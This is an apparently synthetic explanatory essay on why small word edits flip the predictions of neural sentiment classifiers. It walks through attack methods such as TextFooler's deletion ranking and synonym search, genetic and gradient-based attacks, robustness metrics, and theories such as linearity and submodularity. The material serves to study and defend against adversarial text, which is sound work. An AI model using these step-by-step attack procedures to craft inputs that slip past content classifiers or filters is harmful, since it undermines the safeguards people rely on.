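# Why small edits change the predictions of neural text classifiers: feedforward, convolutional and recurrent sentiment models

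## Text classifiers, small edits and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. In sentiment classification, the text is a review, such as one of a film or restaurant, and the categories are "positive" and "negative". Neural networks replaced earlier methods for much of this work in the mid-2010s. On the best-known collection of film reviews, the networks of that period label about nine in ten reviews correctly, but a small change of wording can make them mislabel many of the reviews they had labeled correctly.

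One review in that collection describes a film with "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, ran it through a recurrent network, which labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. They then changed five words. The first two uses of "terrible" became "horrific", the third became "horrifying", "considered" became "regarded" and "kids" became "youngsters". The label switched to positive, with 59.8% confidence, although hardly any reader would take "horrific acting" for praise.

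The same automatic search flipped the label on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the network had classified correctly, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the edited reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Researchers still dispute how many such edits keep the meaning. Earlier work had flipped the labels of recurrent networks, but with word swaps that left the text incoherent.

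### One sentence through three networks

Following a sentence from its letters to its predicted label helps show where an edit can cause an error. A good example is "it was not good, it was actually quite bad", from Goldberg's (2015) *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*.

The first step, tokenisation, cuts the text into units. A word-level tokeniser makes ten tokens here, nine words and a comma; other models cut text into parts of words or single characters. The model then looks up each token in its vocabulary. A word that isn't there gets a shared "unknown" entry or a vector of random numbers, so a misspelling can stop the model from using what it learned about the word. The film reviews used in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) contained 18,765 different words. Ready-made vectors existed for 16,448 of them, and the rest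 started from random values.

Those vectors are the word embeddings. The model replaces each word with its row in a large table, and in Kim's case each row is 300 numbers long. Kim's table came from earlier training on 100 billion words of news text. This training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings. Words with different meanings can also appear in similar surroundings, and in the original table the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". After Kim trained the vectors further on sentiment labels, the nearest neighbour was "terrible".

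A bag-of-words feedforward model averages the ten vectors. A layer then multiplies the average by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero. A second matrix turns the result into one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so logits of 0 for positive and 2 for negative become 12% and 88%.

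The label depends only on which logit is larger. In the film review above, 78.0% confidence in "negative" means the negative logit led by about 1.27, and 59.8% confidence in "positive" means the positive logit led by about 0.40. Five swaps therefore moved the difference by roughly 1.7. An attack succeeds once the difference crosses zero, even if the model has little confidence in the wrong label.

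In the averaging model, replacing one token in a ten-token text shifts the average by a tenth of the distance between the old vector and the new one. In a 200-word review, the shift is a two-hundredth of that distance. Whether the shift changes the prediction depends on how steeply the later layers respond. Averaging also discards word order. The sentence "it was not bad, it was actually quite good" expresses the opposite opinion to Goldberg's sentence, but the two have exactly the same average because they contain the same words.

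A convolutional network, or CNN, keeps local word order. Kim's model slides a window of three words along the sentence, which gives eight windows for ten tokens, such as "it was not" and "was not good". A filter is a set of weights that turns each window into a single number, and max pooling keeps only the largest of the eight numbers. Kim used 100 filters for each of three window sizes (three, four and five words), so a text of any length ends up as 300 numbers, which a final layer turns into logits. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes the same design as stacking the word vectors into a matrix, one row per token, and running the filters down it as if it were an image.

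The twin sentences now differ as inputs, because one contains the window "was not good" and the other "was not bad". The effect of a word swap also changes. A new word alters at most three of the three-word windows, and it alters a filter's pooled number only if one of those windows held the maximum or now exceeds it. Many edits therefore leave a given filter's output unchanged, although a well-placed one can remove the strongest signal in the text.

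A recurrent network, or RNN, processes the tokens in order and carries a state forward. After each token it computes a new state from the old state and the token's vector, so the state after "bad" depends on all ten tokens. In the plain version the training signal from the end of a long text fades before it reaches the early words. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with a separate memory vector and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token and the previous output. It multiplies another vector entry by entry; values near 0 block an entry and values near 1 let it through. At each token the LSTM computes

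new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × proposed update

and an output gate decides how much of the memory shows in that step's output. After "not" the memory can hold the negation, so that "good" produces a different update than it would after "very". Some classifiers compute the logits from the last output alone. The one that Alzantot and colleagues attacked averages the outputs of all steps.

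In a gated recurrent network, each state feeds into the next, so swapping the fourth token changes every later state. The gates can damp or amplify the change at each step.

All three networks learn the same way. Training adjusts the weights, and often the embeddings, to reduce a loss, which measures the error on a set of labelled reviews. The usual loss has no term that requires a review and its paraphrase to receive the same label, so whether they do depends on the solution that training happens to find.

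### Adversarial examples and allowed edits

Write f for the classifier, x for a text that it labels correctly, and A(x) for the set of allowed edits of x. An edited text x′ is an adversarial example if

x′ ∈ A(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The idea also requires that the correct label stay the same. No formula can check that, so robustness depends on how A(x) is defined. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) includes any text whose similarity score with the original is at least some threshold ε. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the words allowed at each position and includes every combination that replaces at most r words. A classifier is robust on x at radius r if it labels every text in that set correctly, and a proof of this is called certified robustness.

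A text of W words with T substitutes for each word has (T+1)^W − 1 possible edited versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). Ten words with five substitutes each allow 60,466,175 versions, and twenty words allow about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Attackers therefore use search methods instead of testing every version.

A character edit changes letters within a word, as in "terrbile" or "terrib1e". A word substitution replaces one word with another, such as "terrible" with "horrific". An insertion keeps the original words and adds anything from one word to a whole distracting sentence. Readers can see all of these edits. In image recognition, where research on adversarial examples began, an attacker can shift thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language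 Processing* that text has no such small steps, because a reader notices a changed word and a slightly shifted word vector usually corresponds to no word at all.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. The most important of these is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how strongly the output responds to a change in each word vector. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) notes that the algorithm used to train a network also computes this gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Most black-box attacks on sentiment models assume that these outputs include confidence scores as well as labels, which is much more than many public services reveal.

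### How a word-substitution search works

*TextAttack* (2020), which introduced a widely used software library, splits every attack into four parts: a goal (here, any wrong label), a transformation that generates edits, constraints that rule out bad ones, and a search method for choosing which edit to try next. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) organises its survey around the same four parts. TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' black-box attack, is the standard example. Suppose a model labels Goldberg's sentence negative with 88% confidence (the confidence figures below are invented).

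1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If deleting "bad" takes it from 88% to 60%, the importance of "bad" is 0.28; if deleting "actually" leaves 87%, its importance is 0.01. Words whose deletion flips the label by itself get extra weight, and function words such as "the" drop out.
2. List candidates for the top word. TextFooler takes up to 50 nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. It uses counter-fitted vectors, a special set adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms, since ordinary vectors would offer "good" for "bad".
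3. Filter them. A candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word. A separate network, a sentence encoder, must also rate the edited sentence as close enough in meaning.
4. Keep the best swap. The attacker submits a version of the sentence for each surviving candidate. If some of them flip the label, the one closest in meaning wins and the search ends. If none does, the attacker keeps the swap that lowers the confidence most: "poor" at 71%, say, over "lousy" at 80%.
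5. Repeat with the next word in the ranking, starting from the edited sentence, until the label flips or the words run out.

This takes few queries. Against an LSTM, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 126 per text for single sentences and 666 for full film reviews. Other methods search more widely. Beam search keeps several promising versions at each step. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues keeps 60 edited versions, recombines the most successful and mutates the results, for up to 20 rounds.

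In step 3, the sentence encoder in TextFooler's published pseudocode compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not with the original, so a series of small, acceptable shifts can add up to a large one.

### Measuring the damage

Most of the experiments use the same few collections of English text. IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews, averaging about 215 words, half for training and half for testing. MR (Movie Reviews) consists of 10,662 single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words each. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, extends MR with finer labels from very negative to very positive, and its two-label version, SST-2, leaves out the neutral sentences. Yelp has 560,000 training reviews of businesses, labeled negative for one or two stars and positive for four or five. AG News, the usual comparison from outside sentiment analysis, contains short news items labeled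 as world, sports, business, or science and technology.

If, for example, a model labels 900 of 1,000 test reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then searches for an edit to each of those 900 reviews that makes the model mislabel it, and finds one for 600. The model still gets 300 of the 1,000 right, so its accuracy under attack is 30%. The robustness gap is the difference between the two accuracies, 60 percentage points. The attack success rate is 600 out of 900, or about 67%.

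The accuracy gap and the success rate measure different things. In the results of Jin and colleagues, a CNN's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 0.0% on IMDB and from 78.0% to 2.8% on MR. The success rates are nearly the same, at 100% and about 96%, but the gaps are 89.2 and 75.2 points. Most of the difference between the gaps is due to the CNN's lower starting accuracy on MR, not to greater robustness.

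Neither figure can be interpreted without knowing which attack produced it. Yoo and colleagues showed this by varying the attack while keeping the model fixed. The model was BERT, a pretrained transformer from the generation after the three networks described here. They took substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, HowNet (a database that describes words by basic units of meaning) and WordNet (a database of synonyms). The table gives the success rate on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per review in brackets.

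| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy search over all words | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

In the greedy row, the attack success rate against the same model ranges from 39.5%, which makes the model look fairly robust, to 93.2%, which makes it look nearly defenceless. The candidate lists don't explain all of this difference, because the meaning filters also differ somewhat between the columns. Within a column, changing the search method changes the success rate by 17 to 24 points and the number of queries by a factor of more than 200. Success rates from two papers therefore can't show which of two models is more robust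 if each model was tested with a different attack.

The edit budget matters as much. Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change at most 20% of the words, which means four words in a typical MR sentence and 43 in an average IMDB review. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the budget on a bidirectional LSTM. For 200 MR sentences, with at most five candidate words per position, they checked every possible combination of swaps, so the results don't depend on the strength of a search method. One swap was enough to produce a wrong label for 36% of the sentences, two for 58%, three for 72% and four for 78%.

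*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reruns TextFooler with stricter filters. The sentence encoder always compares the edited text with the original, and the similarity thresholds are higher. These changes sharply reduce the attack's success rate. Measured robustness therefore also depends on what the experimenter counts as the same text.

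An attack's success rate needs to be compared with the effect of random swaps of the same kind to tell whether a model breaks under almost any rewording or only under rare combinations found by a search. On IMDB, Yang and colleagues' attack found a harmful edit for 89.9% of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, with about 4.5 swaps on average. They also drew 5,000 random versions of each of 1,000 test reviews from the set of allowed edits, with up to a quarter of the words replaced. For 90.66% of the reviews, more than nine in ten of the random versions kept the correct label, even though these versions were more heavily edited than the attack's. The number of possible texts grows so fast with each additional swap that most random draws replace close to the maximum number of words, around 50 in an average review.

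The older network, a bidirectional LSTM, is less robust but shows a similar pattern. On MR, the attack changed 74% of its correct labels, while 79% of the sentences passed the nine-in-ten test under random swaps. Almost every text can be altered by a harmful edit, yet harmful edits are a small share of the possible edits. Any explanation has to account for both facts. The random-order row in the table above randomises the order in which words are replaced but still picks the most damaging substitute for each, so it is not a random-swap control.

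Researchers have proposed four explanations for why small edits change a classifier's predictions. The first is that the network is too sensitive to its input, so a small change in the word vectors causes a large change in the logits. The second is that the model learns accidental links between particular words and labels from its training data. The third is that the prediction depends on a few tokens, so changing or garbling them removes the evidence for it. The fourth is that many of the edits really do change what the text says, so the model is not always wrong to change its prediction.

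## The view that classifiers respond too sharply to their inputs

Suppose a model labels a review negative because the logit for "negative" is 2.0 higher than the logit for "positive". This margin corresponds to 88% confidence. Suppose each word swap moves the margin up or down by 0.25 (the numbers are invented). A single swap then lowers the confidence to 85% at worst. But an attacker who finds eight swaps that all push towards "positive" can bring the margin to zero, and a ninth such swap changes the label.

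Eight swaps in random directions mostly cancel out. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √8, or about 0.7, so a margin of 2 usually ends up between 1.3 and 2.7. If the effects vary in size around 0.25, their total is roughly normally distributed and the label flips in about 0.2% of cases. If every effect is exactly 0.25, the margin reaches zero only when all eight swaps lower it, which has a one in 256 chance.

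In general, *n* aligned swaps of size *d* move the margin by *nd*, while *n* random ones typically move it by about *d*√*n*. With the 43 swaps that Alzantot and colleagues allow in an average IMDB review, aligned swaps of 0.25 move the margin by 10.75 and random ones by about 1.6.

On this view, the problem is the function the network has learned. Its output shifts slightly in response to many edits that should not affect it, and these shifts add up when someone selects and combines those edits. The five swaps that turned "terrible acting" into "horrific acting" fit this pattern, since together they moved the margin by about 1.7, an average of 0.34 each.

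### The linearity argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, developed this argument for images. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results, which gives the dot product w·x. Adding a small change η to the image changes the output by w·η. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the most effective change moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With *n* pixels and an average weight of size *m*, the output then changes by

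ε × m × n.

The limit ε can be too small for anyone to see, but *n* can be very large. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so if the weights are of similar size, the aligned change has about √784, or 28, times the effect of a typical random change with steps of the same size.

A neural network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues treated it as if it were, close to the original image. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moved each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

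η = ε × sign(gradient of the loss).

This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient calculation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper feedforward network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. If deep networks behaved very irregularly around each image, a method designed for linear models shouldn't work so well on them.

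Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction and recorded the logits. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. The experiment tested an earlier explanation, that small pockets of error are scattered among the correctly classified images as the rational numbers are among the reals. Such pockets would have made the wrong label come and go as the step size changed.

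Linearity may also explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made against one model tends to fool another. If different networks learn roughly the same weights from the same task, a change aligned with one set of weights is roughly aligned with the others. When the deep network and the linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular learned points, the figure was 54.3%.

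The contrast between aligned and random changes also appeared in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. The error rate on attacked digits was 89.4% without noise, 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The noise's dot product with any fixed direction averages zero, so the network rarely trains on the changes that an attacker would choose.

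A neural text classifier takes word vectors as input. At 300 numbers per word, an average IMDB review of 215 words becomes 64,500 numbers. An attacker who could adjust each number slightly would be in the same position as one attacking an image classifier. But a text attacker can only choose words, and each swap replaces all 300 of that word's numbers with values fixed by the embedding table.

The additive logic still holds exactly in the simplest case. Take a model that averages the word vectors and computes the margin directly from the average with a weight vector w. Replacing a word with vector v by one with vector v′, in a text of W words, changes the margin by

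w·(v′ − v) / W.

In a linear classifier, the effect of one word swap doesn't depend on any other, so an attacker can find the best substitute for each word separately and then make the most damaging swaps first. Adding a hidden layer, a pooling step or a recurrent state makes the effect of each swap depend on the others.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues provides a rough check on this arithmetic. About 4.5 chosen swaps flipped BERT's label on an IMDB review, while around 50 random swaps usually did not. If every swap were as strong as the chosen ones, the total effect of 50 random swaps would have a standard deviation of √50 / 4.5, or about 1.6 times the margin, and about a quarter of the random versions of a review would get the wrong label. In the experiment, the share was below a tenth for most reviews. The arithmetic fits this result if a typical swap is at most about half as strong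 as a chosen one. Addition can therefore explain much of the difference between chosen and random edits, provided that some words matter more than others.

### Following the gradient through a recurrent network

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this method to recurrent networks, whose state feeds back into itself. To handle this feedback, they unfolded the network into a chain with one copy for each word, all sharing the same weights. Because the chain has no loops, the ordinary chain rule of calculus applies.

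For a plain recurrent network whose state h is a single number, each step computes

h_t = φ(w h_(t−1) + u x_t + b),

where φ is the activation function, x_t is the input at step t, and w, u and b are learned. The effect of word t on the final state h_T is then a product:

∂h_T/∂x_t = (φ′_T w) × (φ′_(T−1) w) × … × (φ′_(t+1) w) × (φ′_t u).

Each φ′ is the slope of the activation function at that step, and each word after the change contributes one factor. With factors of 0.9, a change made twenty words before the end keeps 12% of its effect, and with factors of 1.1 its effect grows almost sevenfold. In a network with a larger state the factors are matrices, and multiplying them can likewise shrink or amplify the effect.

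The LSTM's separate memory helps keep such products from shrinking towards zero or growing out of control during training. It can also carry the effect of an edit to an early word through to the output. Goodfellow and colleagues list LSTMs among the networks deliberately designed to be nearly linear so that they are easier to train. They see a general tension between making models easy to optimise and making them hard to perturb.

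The Jacobian is the full table of derivatives, with one entry for each pair of input and output. Papernot and colleagues computed it for an LSTM that averages its outputs over all the words and then assigns a label. Each word had a vector of 128 numbers, so the Jacobian gave 128 derivatives per word. Lowering a coordinate with a positive derivative, or raising one with a negative derivative, lowers the score of the current label.

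The attacker would like to move all 128 coordinates in the desired directions, but only 10,000 dictionary words are available, and there may be no word that does this exactly. For a chosen position, the algorithm searches the dictionary for the word whose difference from the original has signs that best match the desired increases and decreases. It substitutes that word, checks the label, and moves to another position if the label hasn't changed.

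Papernot and colleagues trained the model on a little over 2,000 film reviews and tested it on 500. Its accuracy was 100% on the training reviews and 78.21% on the test reviews. The attack flipped the label of every training review by changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06, about 13% of the text.

This was early evidence that gradients can guide an attack on a recurrent text classifier, but weak evidence that small changes are enough. The attack targeted the reviews the model had trained on, and the gap between 100% and 78% shows that the model had largely memorised them. The algorithm also had no rule for preserving meaning or grammar. In the published example, it changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A classifier that counts "excellent" as evidence of praise is working as its designers intended,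 even if the whole sentence should still count as negative.

The finite dictionary creates a wider problem for gradient methods. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that adding a gradient step to a word vector typically gives a point that is not the vector of any word. One remedy, which *TextBugger* (2018) uses as a baseline for its attack, is to move from that point to the nearest real word. But after a small step the nearest word may be the original one, and after a large step it may lie in quite a different direction from the step.

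Another remedy restricts the step to directions that lead from the original word towards its neighbours in the embedding space. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports a case in which this method swapped only "this" for "that", and the predicted sentiment changed from negative to positive. Neither word expresses an opinion, so the example fits excessive sensitivity much better than "Excellent" does. Earlier methods, which let the vector move in any direction, hardly ever produced such texts. The example shows that the fault exists, but not how common it is.

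Attackers can also use gradients for tasks other than choosing a replacement word. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes attacks that use the gradient to rank words by their influence, similar to the ranking TextFooler produces by deleting words. It also describes a method that represents a character edit as a vector marking which letters would change. The derivative of the loss along that vector estimates how much the edit would raise the loss, so the attacker can compare many spellings without running the network on each one.

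### Why a search finds the right combination

The number of possible combinations of edits grows exponentially with the length of the text, yet simple searches need only a few hundred attempts to find one that changes the classifier's prediction. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2019), Lei, Wu and colleagues asked when such a search should succeed.

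An attacker starts with a text, a list of substitutes for each word and a limit of *m* replacements, and looks for the combination that gives the wrong label the highest score. For classifiers in general this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the length of the text.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a given target. It assigns each word in a text a number from the list. Keeping a word adds its number to a total, replacing it adds zero, and the classifier's score depends on how close the total comes to the target. An attacker who could always find the best set of replacements could then solve every case of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

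The hardness comes from the worst cases, in which the value of one swap depends intricately on the others. Real classifiers may be more regular. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that adding a word to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

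f(X ∪ {s}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {s}) − f(Y), whenever X is contained in Y and s is outside Y.

Under this condition, an attacker can search greedily, adding the most useful word at each step and never reconsidering. Because returns diminish, at least one word in the best set of *m* words would close at least 1/m of the remaining gap between the current score and that set's score. The greedy search picks a word at least as good. After *m* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of its original size, which is below 1/e, or about 37%. The search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement.

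The greedy search can achieve its guaranteed improvement and still fail to flip the label. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and the best eight swaps would lower it by 2.4, enough to flip the label. The greedy search is only certain to lower it by about 1.5. The theorem guarantees a flip only if the best eight swaps could lower the margin by more than about 3.2.

Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified models. In the convolutional model, diminishing returns come from max pooling. A new window raises a filter's pooled value only by as much as its response exceeds the current maximum, so the higher that maximum is, the less another window adds. The proof assumes non-overlapping windows, nonnegative output weights, and swaps that only raise the filters' responses. It also leaves out the softmax.

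The recurrent model's state is a single number. The model's recurrent and output weights are positive, and its activation function never decreases and is concave, meaning that its slope never rises as the input grows. Each further push on the state therefore has less effect than the one before.

Ordinary classifiers don't meet these conditions. Kim's windows overlap, and a usual output layer has both positive and negative weights because some filters count against a label. Lei and colleagues' own LSTM has 512 hidden units, and its gates multiply values together, so one swap can increase the effect of another. The activation functions are also a poor fit, because the function that sets negative values to zero is convex, and the hyperbolic tangent, common in recurrent networks, is concave only for positive inputs.

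The theorems therefore show how a greedy search could be nearly optimal but do not prove that it is for the models under attack, where the evidence is empirical. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT, particle swarm beat the greedy search over all words by only 3 to 12 percentage points. A method that picks one word at a time should fall much further behind if the effects of swaps depended on each other as intricately as in the subset-sum construction.

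### How far a word can move safely

Attack success rates depend on the attacker's search and word lists. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried to measure sensitivity more directly, as a distance. They let the vectors at one or more positions in a text move while keeping the other words fixed. The maximal safe radius is the largest distance within which no movement changes the label, so it is small for a model that responds too sharply.

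Computing the exact radius is also NP-hard, so La Malfa and colleagues place it between two bounds. For the lower bound they use existing verification tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones. These tools draw a box containing every vector within distance ε of the input, replace each curved activation function with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it, and calculate the range of values each layer can output. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, ε is a lower bound on the radius. The true radius may be larger because the lines only approximate the function.

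The upper bound on the radius comes from replacing words in the text with other real words. If a replacement changes the label, the radius can't be larger than the distance to that replacement. The search takes candidates from up to 1,000 or 10,000 of a word's nearest neighbours and filters them by part of speech. It arranges replacements in a tree, with single replacements at the first level and combinations below, and spends more time on the branches that have lowered the model's confidence most.

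In La Malfa and colleagues' illustration, "odd" lies within the lower bound around "strange", so replacing "strange" with "odd" provably doesn't change the label. "Timeless" lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the method can't determine whether that replacement would change the label.

A CNN trained on SST learned its word vectors along with the sentiment task. The average lower bound for changing one word fell steeply as these vectors got longer. The table gives the bound as a fraction of the diameter of the embedding space, the largest possible distance between two vectors.

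| Numbers per word vector | Lower bound on safe radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.278 | 75.0% |
| 10 | 0.141 | 75.6% |
| 25 | 0.023 | 75.7% |
| 50 | 0.004 | 81.1% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 81.8% |

La Malfa and colleagues connect the fall to the linearity argument, since more dimensions give an attacker more small effects to add up. Part of the fall comes from expressing the bound in units of the diameter, which itself grows with the number of dimensions. Without that scaling, the bound falls from 0.623 to 0.023, a factor of 27. In a linear model with a fixed margin and weights of a fixed typical size, the distance to the boundary would shrink with the square root of the number of dimensions, so twenty times as many dimensions would make it only 4.5 times smaller.

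Something besides dimension must account for the rest. The larger models may have steeper responses, or the verification tool's straight-line approximations may fit them less tightly, which would lower the bound without changing the true radius. La Malfa and colleagues' search with real words gave mixed results, although they regard it as confirming the trend. On a collection of short news items, the search found a harmful single-word swap for 96.5% of the texts when the word vectors had 50 numbers and for 89.7% when they had 100. Those vectors came from GloVe, a standard set built from word co-occurrences, so the comparison with SST isn't exact, but a smaller guaranteed radius didn't make the model easier to fool with actual words.

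The method also proved that, for some IMDB reviews, no single-word replacement could change the label given by a CNN with short learned vectors. The safe radius for these reviews was larger than the whole embedding space, so even an antonym or a word that made no sense in the sentence would leave the label unchanged. La Malfa and colleagues used at most 100 words of each review, and in a text of that length the evidence can be spread across enough words that changing one makes little difference.

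Text length has the same effect in the search results. With learned vectors of 50 numbers, a single swap changed the label of 6.0% of IMDB reviews and 52.2% of SST sentences. Many of these swaps also change the meaning, because the filter checks only grammar. In one case it allowed "horrible" and "horribly" to become "gratifying" and "decently". The percentages measure how easily a word change affects the model, and they would be lower if the search had to preserve the reviewer's opinion.

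The distance between two word vectors is also an imperfect measure of whether swapping the words preserves a text's sentiment. When a model learns its vectors from sentiment labels, words with the same polarity tend to lie close together, and La Malfa and colleagues found the safe radius a reasonable guide to robustness in that case. But GloVe's vectors, like Kim's original ones, can place "good" and "bad" close together. A small safe radius around "good" may then mean only that the model correctly distinguishes it from "bad".

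### How well linearity describes text classifiers

Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenge the linearity argument even for images in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that the effect of an aligned change grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original output w·x, so the ratio between them stays constant as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. They enlarged images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by about 50. Making a linear classifier mislabel 99% of the digits then took a change of about 0.16 per pixel, almost the same as at the original size.

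The objection also applies to text. A longer review gives an attacker more words to change, but it usually contains more evidence for the correct label. If both grow in proportion, the share of words the attacker has to change stays the same, so the number rises. As this reasoning would predict, La Malfa and colleagues found that long reviews were much harder to flip with a single swap than short sentences.

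Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Half of each image is random noise, and the other half is entirely black or entirely white, depending on the class. The classifier learns to give the noise no weight, so the only way to change its prediction is to darken or lighten the other half enough to change the image's actual class. Linearity allows small effects to add up, but it doesn't determine whether the model gives weight to irrelevant features.

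"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" argues that adversarial examples appear when the boundary between the classes lies close to the data. Training data may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction with little variation and still separate the training examples well, but a small change to an input in that direction can then move it across the boundary. In the paper's experiments, regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced this effect in linear classifiers. The experiments didn't include text, where a possible counterpart is a direction in the embedding space along which ordinary reviews seldom vary but some synonym swaps move the input.

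Many image networks are piecewise linear, which allows a more direct test. They divide the space of inputs into regions and behave exactly linearly inside each one. If linearity explains adversarial examples, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity as the explanation for the networks tested, but not approximate linearity, because a function can bend many times and still keep falling in roughly the same direction.

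For text, Lei and colleagues' comparison of search methods gives the most useful evidence. If a classifier were close to linear over the distance of a word swap, its gradient would predict the effect of every swap:

new score ≈ old score + gradient · (v′ − v), summed over the changed words.

Finding the best attack would then be easy. The attacker would calculate the predicted gain for each substitute, keep the best one for each word and make the *m* swaps with the largest predicted gains. Lei and colleagues compared a method of this kind with two that run the network to measure the effects of swaps. The first tries single replacements and keeps the best. The second, which they proposed, uses the gradient only to choose up to five influential positions, then tests combinations of substitutes at those positions and repeats the process.

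All three attacked the same word-level CNN with the same lists of substitutes. The table shows their success rates on Yelp reviews, fake-news detection and spam filtering.

| Search method | Yelp, 5% of words | Yelp, 20% of words | Fake news, 20% | Spam, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient predicts the effect of each swap | 4.2% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Greedy, by measured effect | 12.7% | 45.0% | 28.4% | 24.9% |
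| Gradient chooses positions, measured effect chooses words | 20.7% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 45.3% |

On Yelp, when a fifth of the words could be changed, swaps chosen by the linear prediction flipped 9.1% of the labels, while those chosen by the combined method flipped 55.9%. The lists contained swaps that would have flipped more labels, but the gradient alone wasn't enough to find them.

The comparison between the two stronger methods is flawed because Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout on during the attack. The network randomly turned off some of its units each time it ran, and that noise can hide the effect of a single swap. This hurts the method that changes one word at a time more than the one that changes several together. The flaw can't explain why the linear prediction did poorly, though, because even the one-word method succeeded about five times as often on Yelp.

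Lei and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. A gradient describes the function only very close to the original vector, but the vectors of synonyms can be far apart. Activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, also have corners where the slope changes abruptly.

Max pooling in a CNN also adds corners. Suppose a filter's strongest window scores 5.0 and the next strongest 4.6, and a swap lowers the first to 2.0. The gradient predicts that the pooled value will fall by 3.0, but it falls by only 0.4, because the second window's score becomes the maximum. The gradient can also miss a harmful swap that creates a new maximum in a different window.

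*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) later reported a gradient-based search that reduced a transformer's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. The poor results in Lei and colleagues' test are therefore evidence only against relying on a single linear prediction made from the original text. A search that recomputes the gradient as the text changes can follow a curved function.

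The part of the linear account that remains is that many small effects can add up to a large one. A search can find edits whose effects push the prediction in the same direction, while the effects of random edits mostly cancel. This fits the findings that greedy searches succeed and random swaps do relatively little harm, and it doesn't require the network to be linear over the whole distance between two synonyms. The account's more specific claim, that the slope at the original text predicts which swaps will be harmful, fails for the CNN that Lei and colleagues tested.

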